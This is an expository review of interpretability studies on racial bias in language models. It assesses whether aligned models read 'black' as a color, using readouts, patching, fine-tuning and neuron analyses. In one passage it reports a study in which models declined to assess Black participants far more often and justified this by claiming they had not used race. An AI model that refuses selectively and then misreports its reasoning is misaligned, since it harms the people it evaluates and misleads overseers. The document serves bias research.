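The names are a flawed reference point because they change the word as well as its meaning. "DeShawn" can't be a color, so a reader could choose "race" from the name alone. The comparison lacks a score for the word "black" in a plainly racial context. Sun and colleagues used a suitable prompt, "Race: black and white", in their steering experiments. If its hidden states also scored above zero, the readout couldn't recognize the racial sense of "black", and the score of 0.188 would be weak evidence about ambiguous prompts.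 If they scored near -0.3, the color interpretation would have much stronger support.

In their summary of the study, Sun and colleagues state that aligned models are 52.2 percent less likely to represent race internally. The race-blind scores can't confirm that figure because they are differences between changes in probability, and calculating a percentage reduction requires the probabilities themselves.

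The readings also come from a different model than the behavior they're supposed to explain. The 70B model had the low explicit bias of 8.13 percent, but the table's readings came from the hidden states of the aligned 8B model, which had an explicit bias of 61.1 percent and an implicit bias of 97.3 percent. Because the 8B model doesn't reliably reject stereotypes, its hidden states can't show how the 70B model rejects them. Applying the same readout to the 70B model would be a more direct test.

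### What the layer curves add

The race-blind score is an average over all 32 source layers, so it can't show at which layers a model overlooks race. A score of 0.188 could come from 0.188 at every layer, from about 0.55 at the first 11 layers and zero at the other 21, or from about 0.55 at the last 11 and zero before that. The claim that aligned models overlook race in *early* hidden states needs evidence from individual layers.

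Sun and colleagues do plot the changes in probability against the source layer. They compare the shapes of the aligned model's curves by correlating them across the 32 layers:

| Curve for ambiguous "black" and "white", compared with | "Race" | "Color" | "Race" minus "color" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", purely as colors | 0.943 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Names | -0.269 | -0.117 | -0.245 |

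They take the high correlations as evidence that the model treats the ambiguous words as colors. But the two kinds of prompt differ mainly in one added sentence, so anything that makes some layers easier to read than others would give both curves a similar shape. For example, a hidden state from layer 30 may not work well when inserted at layer 2, whatever sense of "black" it carries. A correlation also ignores the height of the curves, so it would stay the same if one whole curve were shifted toward "race". The curves' similar heights, 0.188 and 0.189, are better evidence.

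The negative correlations with names are weak. The correlation for the difference between the two answers has a p-value of 0.177, so one at least this far from zero would occur about 18 percent of the time if the curves were unrelated. Neighboring layers also have similar hidden states, so 32 layers provide fewer than 32 independent observations. The result is consistent with no relationship, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a reverse correlation that supports their hypothesis.

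After only a layer or two, the hidden state at "black" may contain little beyond the word's identity, so the answer may reflect only how the reader interprets the word by itself. One could check this by typing "black" into the question in place of "something", with no insertion. If the aligned model already prefers "color" there, a similar preference at layer 2 doesn't show that it has interpreted the word-pairing prompt in any particular way.

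The curves for the base and aligned models would show that alignment makes the model overlook race early on only if they separated in the early layers and the readout worked on both models there. The base model's scores give good reason to doubt that the readout works on both. Much of the support for the claim that this happens early comes instead from the steering and fine-tuning experiments, where changing early layers reduced bias the most.

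### The SelfIE descriptions

A choice between "race" and "color" can't reveal a third interpretation, so Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE to get open-ended descriptions of the hidden states at "black" and "white". After looking through the descriptions for common themes, they sorted them into descriptions about race, descriptions about color, and ones with no useful meaning, such as a repetition of the instruction. GPT-4o assigned the initial categories, and at least two researchers then checked each label.

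The color descriptions include a sentence about whether to use black or white ink in a pen. The race descriptions range from historical information about Black student organizations to first-person declarations, including a promise to speak out against discrimination. Some are openly racist. In one sentence from the aligned 70B model, the speaker denies being a racist and then claims to be a white supremacist.

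These are the average numbers of hidden states with descriptions related to race:

| Model | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 129.64 | 96.44 |
| Aligned | 51.89 | 24.75 |

The counts almost certainly come from the 70B models, though the published table doesn't give a size. All the examples that Sun and colleagues print are from 70B models, and some come from layers 77 and 79, which the 8B model doesn't have. The counts also fit the 70B models better if they are averages per prompt. The ambiguous prompts contain "black" and "white" twice each, so the 8B model would provide 4 × 32 = 128 hidden states, fewer than the base model's average of 129.64, while the 70B model provides 320. On that assumption, about 30 percent of the base model's descriptions on implicit prompts concerned race, compared with about 8 percent of the aligned model's.

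This reduction of roughly 74 percent is consistent with the race-blind scores, and it comes from the model size that shows the behavior in question. But the number of racial descriptions also fell by 60 percent on explicit prompts, where the aligned model is supposed to recognize race and reject the stereotype. The aligned model gave fewer racial descriptions on explicit prompts (51.89) than the base model gave on implicit ones (96.44), yet its bias level was 8.13 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the base model. So the amount of racial content in the descriptions doesn't predict bias across the two models.

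It does better within the aligned model, where explicit prompts produced about twice as many racial descriptions as implicit ones, compared with only 1.3 times as many in the base model. However, the absolute difference was slightly larger in the base model, at 33 versus 27. Whether alignment has a special effect on ambiguous prompts therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. It is clearer that alignment reduces racial descriptions for both kinds of prompt.

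Like the race-blind score, the counts combine all layers, so they can't show that the change begins in the early ones. The labeling procedure also doesn't mention hiding from the labelers which model wrote each description. This matters more for vague descriptions about identity or community than for descriptions about ink.

### Each model reads itself

In both readouts, the base and aligned models each interpret their own hidden states. Alignment changes both the weights that produce the hidden states and the weights that turn them into an answer. Fewer mentions of race could therefore mean that the aligned model's hidden states contain less about race, or that the model is less likely to mention race even when its hidden states contain it.

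A reader could realistically be reluctant to mention race. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic play a game in which a participant reports the color of a chip drawn from one of two urns. The model has to estimate how reliable the participant is. An estimate of 0.5 makes the report worthless, which they count as declining to assess the person. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined in 46 percent of sessions when the participant was described as Black and in 9 percent when the participant was described as white. The models often justified declining with the claim that they hadn't used the participant's race. A reader with similar training might leave race out of a description even when the hidden state carries it.

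This concern applies mainly to SelfIE, where the reader can write anything. In the fixed-choice question, "race" is one of the two permitted answers, and the aligned model's hidden states at names shift its answer strongly toward "race" (a score of -0.345). A general tendency to avoid mentioning race therefore can't explain why the model favors "color" for "black". It could still have a more specific tendency to treat the word "black" as a color, which the results for names can't rule out.

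The base model's scores are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take values near zero to mean that the base model is aware of both senses of "black". If so, the score should move away from zero when only one sense is possible, but it hardly does. In implicit prompts, the base model scores -0.038 for names and -0.022 when the prompt specifies colors, a difference of 0.016. The same two conditions differ by 0.534 in the aligned model, more than 30 times as much. The order of the base model's scores also makes little sense, since "black" in explicit prompts appears slightly more racial than the names do.

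The readout probably doesn't work well on the base model, because it's hard to believe that the model associates a name like Jamel equally with a race and a color. The question instructs the model to choose an answer, but the base model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may assign most of its probability to other words. If "race" and "color" together receive only 10 percent, before and after the insertion, the score can't go beyond about 0.1 in either direction, however clear the hidden state is. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two would correct for this, but it wouldn't help if the inserted vector doesn't affect the model's choice between the two words.

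Base models also respond weakly to forced choices about other subjects. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, gave 29 models pairs of résumés that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status, and asked them to select a candidate by answering "1" or "2". A statistical model based on the candidates' characteristics explained almost nothing about the base models' choices, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of about 0, compared with 0.29 for the aligned models. In ten matched pairs, which included both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, alignment increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. The base models barely responded even to education and experience, but this doesn't show that they represent good and bad candidates as equal.

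The same problem may affect the behavioral comparison. On implicit prompts, the 70B base model has a bias of 64.1 percent and the aligned model 91.4 percent, where random pairing would give 50 percent. Sun and colleagues interpret this as alignment increasing the bias. But the base model may have the same association between "black" and negative words and follow the instruction less consistently, which would bring its score closer to 50 percent. Alignment would then have made the association more visible without changing how the model interprets "black".

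### Swapping the readers

Each of the two sets of hidden states can go into either of the two models. Let $S(\text{source}, \text{reader})$ be the race-blind score for ambiguous implicit prompts, with A for aligned and B for base. The study reports only $S(A,A) = 0.188$ and $S(B,B) = -0.022$. With one more combination, the difference of 0.210 splits into two parts:

$$S(A,A) - S(B,B) = \underbrace{S(A,A) - S(B,A)}_{\text{change in hidden states}} + \underbrace{S(B,A) - S(B,B)}_{\text{change in reader}}$$

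If the base model's hidden states scored 0.150 with the aligned reader, for instance, the change in the hidden states would account for 0.038 of the difference and the change in the reader for 0.172, so most of the apparent race blindness would come from the reader. If they scored -0.010, nearly all of the difference would come from the hidden states, as Sun and colleagues suppose.

The swap should include the names, because they show whether the aligned reader can interpret the base model's hidden states at all. Three outcomes would be informative:

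| Aligned reader's score for the base model's "black" and "white" | Its score for the base model's names | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near -0.3 | Alignment moved "black" and "white" toward color |
| Near 0.19 | Near -0.3 | The base model's hidden states already favored color |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The reader can't interpret the base model's hidden states |

The last outcome would leave the question unanswered, and it could happen if alignment changed the coordinates of the hidden states. But the swap has a good chance of working, because the two models have the same architecture and began with the same weights, and translators for the tuned lens transferred from LLaMA to a fine-tuned chat model with little loss.

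The opposite swap, in which the base model reads the aligned model's hidden states, tests the base reader. The aligned model's hidden states at names evidently contain information that a reader can use to answer "race". If the base reader scores them near zero, either it can't use this kind of information or the two models' coordinates differ too much. To tell these apart, one could ask the base model the same question in ordinary text, with "DeShawn" or "purple" in place of "something". If its answers stay close to even, the problem is the question, not the hidden states. A prompt with a few solved examples, such as "purple: color", would probably suit a base model better than a direct instruction.

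For SelfIE, the equivalent would be to have the aligned 70B model describe the hidden states of both models, and then have the base model do the same. This requires more computation but no training.

### Related results since 2025

No published study appears to have replicated the race-blind readout, with or without swapped readers. Later studies have reused the word-association task or compared base and aligned models in other ways.

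Wang and colleagues examined individual layers in a different model, Olmo-3-32B. They changed a candidate's stated race from White to Black and measured how far this moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt toward selecting that candidate. The difference that alignment made was near zero in early layers and grew to +0.440 at the last one. Alignment may still change how early layers represent race, because the measurement uses the rows of the output projection for "1" and "2", much as the logit lens would, and such readings often miss what early layers contain. The measurement shows at what depth race begins to favor one answer over the other, rather than where the model first registers race.

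Their behavioral results fit the low bias that Sun and colleagues found with names. When résumés stated race openly, aligned models selected Black candidates about 8 percent more often than otherwise identical white ones. An aligned model can therefore favor Black people when race is clear, which is consistent with a bias level below 50 percent.

Arnold and colleagues provide evidence both for and against the guardrail hypothesis. Explicit race words clearly can activate a learned rule, as the hypothesis requires. But the models cited race as a reason for declining when the description said "Black", and not when it used the Spanish word "negro". They also cited it for the Spanish "indígena" but never for "Indigenous". These models probably recognize "Indigenous" as a description of a group. If recognition isn't enough to activate the rule, a hidden state could represent race without preventing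 a biased answer.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same type of word-association test to compare models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and finds that reasoning reduces some of the bias. This may mean the models can recognize a stereotype when they reason step by step, but the result concerns their answers, not their hidden states.

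*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. It reports a test in which models assigned positive and negative words to "transgender" and "cisgender". The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired the negative words with "transgender". Neither term has a harmless second meaning, such as a color, so the gap between explicit and implicit bias can arise even when a model has no ambiguous word to misread.

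## Testing by intervention where race affects the output

If the aligned model gives stereotyped answers because it treats "black" as a color, then making it treat the word as a race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct by replacing hidden states while the model paired words, and by fine-tuning the model on statements about race. Bias fell in both experiments, and it fell further when they changed earlier layers.

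### Inserting the racial sense of "black"

For the replacement, the researchers ran the model on the prompt "Race: black and white." and saved the hidden states at "black" and "white". They then ran the word-pairing prompts, replacing the hidden states at those two words with the saved ones. This is activation patching with an unambiguous prompt as the source. Each run overwrote ten consecutive layers, and they moved this window from layers 1–10 to layers 23–32.

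Overall, bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The size of the effect depended on the words that the model had to pair:

| Words to pair | No replacement | Reported effect | Layers 5–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and harmless objects | 90.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| Unpleasant and pleasant adjectives | 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Words for guilt and innocence | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

For adjectives and guilt, the reported effect matches the effect at layers 5–14, so the 71.2 percent probably describes the most effective windows, not the average across all windows. Each point on the layer curves averages 40 prompts, so the drop for guilt amounts to 7 prompts. Windows that started after layer 18 had little or no effect.

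### Why early replacements have an advantage

The hidden states at "black" can affect the answer only through attention. After a replacement at layers 5–14, attention can carry the change to other positions in any of the 27 layers from 6 to 32, because the later layers at "black" build on the inserted state. After a replacement at layers 23–32, it can do so only in the 9 layers from 24 to 32. The early replacement would therefore tend to have a larger effect even if the model distinguished race from color equally well at every depth.

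The layer curve is better evidence about when the model stops using the hidden states at the two words. If replacing those states from layer 19 onward changes nothing, other positions have probably received the relevant information by then. This fits the finding by Lepori and colleagues that later positions attend to an ambiguous word most in the middle layers. But the curve doesn't show at which earlier layer the sense of "black" forms, and the window of layers 5–14 extends past the early layers.

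### Whether the replacement disrupts the task

Random pairing would score 50 percent, the same as an unbiased model. Suppose the replacement makes the model choose at random on a share $d$ of the prompts and has no effect on the others. The bias level is then

$$b = 97.3\,(1-d) + 50\,d$$

Setting $b$ to 71.2 gives $d = 0.55$, so random answers on 55 percent of the prompts would produce the reported result without any change in how the model represents race.

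The replacement probably causes some disruption, because the saved hidden states come from a very short prompt with no task in it. Inserting them erases whatever the hidden states at the second "black" held about the instruction and the listed words. Inserting hidden states from "Color: black and white." at the same layers would test for this. If bias fell just as far, the racial content couldn't be the reason. Sun and colleagues don't describe a control with a color prompt or an unrelated one.

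Another useful check is to give the model pairs with an obvious answer, such as "coal, snow", while the replacement is in place. A model that can still do the task should write "black" after "coal". A stricter test would use a case where the hypothesized effect and disruption would change the bias in opposite directions, such as the 70B base model, which has an implicit bias of 64.1 percent. If treating "black" as a color increases bias, inserting hidden states from the color prompt should raise that number, whereas disruption would lower it toward 50.

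### Fine-tuning on statements about race

For the second experiment, Sun and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They added these matrices to the parts of the attention blocks that determine what a position looks for and what information it receives. The training data were 431 sentence pairs written by GPT-4o. In each pair, the input uses "black" and "white" ambiguously, and the output treats them as races.

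They also tested the fine-tuned models on 2,308 explicit prompts and on 1,080 questions from BBQ, a benchmark that describes a situation involving two people and asks a question about them. One of the permitted answers is that the text doesn't say. The last column shows how often a model wrote something relevant and positive without answering the question:

| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | BBQ bias | Non-answers |
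|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| 1–20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 21–32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| 1–32 | – | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Sun and colleagues report that implicit bias was unstable in the model with all 32 layers trained. The confidence intervals averaged 21.3 points wide, compared with 11.9 for layers 1–20 and 8.7 for layers 21–32.

The comparison between early and late layers is uneven. The early group has 20 layers and the late group has 12, so the early group has two thirds more trainable parameters and more layers to act through. It also covers almost two thirds of the model, so its success can't be attributed to the first third. Training layers 1–11 and layers 22–32 separately would be a fairer comparison. Late training still brought implicit bias most of the way to 50 percent.

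The non-answers help show which of these improvements are real. If the rate in the table applies to BBQ, and the late-layer model otherwise answered as before, its non-answers alone would reduce the BBQ score from 46.5 to about 39 percent. The actual score was 40.7 percent, so late training may not have made the model's answers less biased. The early-layer model rarely failed to answer, yet its score fell to 26.4 percent. This is the best evidence that early training did more than disrupt the model. Its implicit score of 42.3 percent is weaker evidence, because random pairing would give nearly the same result.

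It is less clear whether the training taught the model to read "white" and "black" as races or to bring up racial unfairness whenever both words appear. In one example, the input asks whether white and black get the same consideration in the workplace, and the output describes disparities in enforcement and corporate bias. After training, the model's answers to word-pairing prompts included phrases such as "Considering Black and White racial perspectives". Training on sentences that treat the words as races without mentioning unfairness, such as census statistics, would separate the two possibilities.

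The 8B model didn't reliably reject stereotypes before training, so its explicit bias could have fallen to 11.5 percent because it now recognizes race more often or because the examples taught it to reject stereotypes. LoRA also changes the computation at every position in the text, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states at "black" now represent race more strongly. Sun and colleagues could check this by repeating their race-or-color readout on the fine-tuned model.

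It is also unclear which model they trained. An appendix names Meta-Llama-3-8B, the base model, while the rest of the paper refers to the Instruct version. This may only be loose naming, but if the appendix is right, the comparison with 97.3 percent combines the effect of the training with the difference between the two models.

### Race inferred from a name

Other intervention studies look at decisions about people, where race can't be mistaken for a color. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models accept or reject invented applicants for university places and jobs. The profiles didn't state the applicants' race but gave names that suggest one. Gemma 2B Instruct, an 18-layer model from Google, accepted 62 percent of university applicants with White names and about 50 percent of those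 with Black names.

Nguyen and Tan looked for a part of the hidden state that carries the effect of the name. Let $s$ be an application from one person and $t$ an application from another. They keep most of the hidden state of $t$ and replace only the part that lies in a chosen subspace $R$, a set of directions, with the corresponding part from $s$:

$$H'(t) = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

Here $P_R$ keeps the part of a vector inside $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. Training adjusts $R$ until this replacement has the same effect on the decision as changing the name in the text. Suppose Gemma would admit Scott but reject the same application with the name Deandre. Replacing the part of Scott's hidden state inside the trained $R$ with that part from an application by Deandre should then change "Yes" to "No", even if the two applications list different grades.

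The replacement worked best at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Even there, it had almost no systematic effect at the start of the network. It gave the correct decision about 54 percent of the time at layer 5 and 85 percent at layer 10. For job applications, accuracy peaked at 84 percent at layer 12. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has 28 layers, the peak was 72 percent at layers 24 and 25.

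These peaks don't show where the model first infers race. At the last token of the name, accuracy reached only 66 percent, but Nguyen and Tan suggest this is because names differ in length and the positions often failed to line up between applications. The training optimizes the subspace to reproduce decisions, so the subspace may include anything about a name that affects them. It is also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

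To reduce bias, they replaced the part of each hidden state inside $R$ with its average over applicants of all races. They scored the result by comparing the decisions for four otherwise identical applicants of different races. The score ranges from 0, when all four get the same decision, to 50. Averaging reduced Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 for university places and from 8.55 to 5.31 for jobs, and acceptance rates rose by only a few points. Llama's score fell from 14.20 to 9.58 for university places but rose from 26.79 to 37.84 for jobs.

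Nguyen and Tan also ran the kind of control that the word-pairing study needs, removing 500 random dimensions from Gemma's hidden states. The bias score fell to exactly 0 because the model rejected every applicant. Removing the race subspace had the same result for jobs. Since a bias score can improve just because the model has stopped working, it isn't enough to show that an intervention acted on race. They therefore also tracked the overall acceptance rate.

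Their results also suggest that a model may not represent race in one general way. The subspace trained on university applications reduced bias in job applications from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same university profiles as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging within the subspace reduced bias from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire hidden state worked about as well (5.05). The subspace learned from names was also no better than a random one at transferring explicitly stated race from one applicant to another. Sun and colleagues used hidden states at names as the standard for how a model represents race, so this result is a reason to be careful about applying that standard to the word "black".

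### Patient race in clinical text

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, prompted OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to generate fictional patients with a given disease. Of the generated patients with sarcoidosis, 69 percent were Black, compared with 37.6 percent of actual patients in a US study. Of those with hepatitis B, 74 percent were Asian, compared with 21.1 percent in US data.

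They saved the MLP activations at a word such as "Male" in a short sentence and inserted them at the tokens that name the disease, then did the same for race. If $p$ is the probability of the desired race or gender before the patch and $p_*$ the probability afterward, the effect is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

A patch that raises the probability of "Asian" from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance to certainty.

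Patching layer 18 at the last token of the disease's name, with the inserted activations at double strength, made every patient male. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 affected race, but patching a single layer had a much smaller effect than it had on gender. Patching up to 11 neighboring layers together worked better, and the researchers conclude that the model spreads information about race more widely.

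The effect at layer 4 is the clearest sign outside Sun and colleagues' study that early layers can matter. It shows that the model responds when a researcher inserts a race there, but not that the model ordinarily represents a patient's race at the word "sarcoidosis" by layer 4. Like the early replacements in Llama 3, an insertion at layer 4 also has an advantage because most of the model's layers come after it.

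Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to assign a race to patients in hospital records that didn't mention one. They patched the last token of the prompt at layer 20, a layer they had chosen using a separate set of records, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted a risk for Black patients 8.25 percentage points more often than for white patients, though this difference varied considerably with the wording of the question. When the prompt stated the race instead, the difference was 4.3 points.

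In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoder features instead of patches. They looked for features that predict whether a hospital record belongs to a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3 percent of the records mention race. The most predictive feature in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 was active on words such as "African-American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

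Strengthening this feature raised the rate at which the models predicted that a patient would become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed the rates by -1 and 9 points, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. But the prompt required the models to begin their answers with the patient's race. Once they had written "African American", they could have based their predictions on those words, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature affected the predictions directly.

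Removing the feature lowered the share of invented cocaine patients who were Black from 88 to 46 percent, compared with 64 percent when the researchers asked the model to avoid stereotypes. But on more realistic tasks with full patient records, removing seven features related to race from the smaller model and nine from the larger one changed the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" by less than 3 percent. Extending the removal to five layers didn't help.

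Adding racial information at one place can therefore change an answer even when removing it from the same place does almost nothing. The model may have other routes to the same answer, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit with a backup. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that realistic tasks spread racial information over more of the network and entangle it with medical concepts. They examined mostly middle layers, chosen in advance (layer 12 in the smaller model and layer 20 in the larger), so their results don't show whether racial information in earlier layers affects the output.

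### Neurons near the output

Two studies from 2026 found relevant neurons in the last few layers. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity on the final hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then looked for MLP neurons whose output points in the same direction as a probe. They searched only the last four MLP layers, so their results don't cover earlier layers.

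Hu and colleagues found no single neuron for a racial group. The outputs of different neurons favored explicit labels, countries, languages, surnames or terms linked to slavery and colonialism. In a test on clinical sentences that mentioned only a patient's language or country, Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Many of the White patients in the data spoke Russian. When the researchers reversed the effect of neurons associated with explicit Asian labels, the model correctly classified about 80 percent of the cases it had misclassified.

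This shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not that they changed how the model judged the patient. The model had to choose among White, Black or African American, and Asian. Even if the intervention only makes "Asian" less likely, most of these errors will become the correct answer, "White". Neurons associated with countries and languages had less effect, although in Llama they were more active on these sentences. Stronger interventions also began to break the models, and at the highest setting 63 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's responses were unusable.

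In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) studied seven kinds of bias, including nationality but not race, in four languages. They asked models to fill in the blank in sentences such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and, in this example, compared the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". To score a neuron, they estimated how much the gap between the two probabilities grows as the neuron's activity rises from zero to its normal level.

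In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. Neurons for disability bias were an exception, with more of them in layers 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11. Turning off the selected neurons cut the model's bias score on translated versions of BBQ from 0.47 to 0.07. It also cut accuracy on general-knowledge tests from 53 to 43 percent, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the model. The bias scores of two other models fell less, by 22 and 26 percent, and those models lost less accuracy.

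The concentration in the last layers is partly to be expected, because this method measures the effect on the probability of particular words, and neurons in layers 31 and 32 can raise the score of "Women" almost directly. A neuron in layer 6 that helps the model detect a stereotype has to act through many later neurons, and its effect may be small for any one sentence.

### Why the studies point to different depths

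Race appears to matter in early, middle or late layers depending on the study. But the experiments measure different things, often at different positions in the text:

| Study | What the experiment measures | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | How the sense of "black" and "white" affects word pairing | Layers 5–14 of 32 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | How a race inserted at a disease's name affects the invented patient | Layer 4 and layers 18–20 |
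| Nguyen and Tan, Gemma | How race inferred from a name affects a decision, read at the end of the prompt | Layers 10–12 of 18 |
| Nguyen and Tan, Llama | The same | Layers 24–25 of 28 |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Which neurons make a stereotyped answer more probable | Layers 31–32 of 32 |

The table omits the studies by Ahsan and Wallace and Hu and colleagues because they chose their layers in advance.

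All of these results could be true of one model. When a model rejects an applicant named Deandre, it might first associate the name with a race at the position of the name. Attention would then carry this information to the end of the prompt, where later layers combine it with the applicant's grades, and the last layers would raise the score of "No". Changing the hidden state at the name would then have the most effect in early layers, while changing it at the last position would have the most effect in middle or late layers. A search for neurons that favor the word "No" would find them in the final layers. The layer results in the résumé study by Wang and colleagues fit this order.

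This sequence is still a guess, because none of these studies follows race through every step in a single model. The studies also differ in model, task and prompt, and Nguyen and Tan's results show that even the format of a profile can matter. Patching the same word-pairing prompts in Llama 3 8B, layer by layer, at "black" and at the end of the prompt could test the sequence. If the model identifies the sense of "black" early and uses it later, patches at "black" should lose their effect at about the depth where patches at the end of the prompt begin to work. Sun and colleagues' results suggest this would happen by about layer 18.
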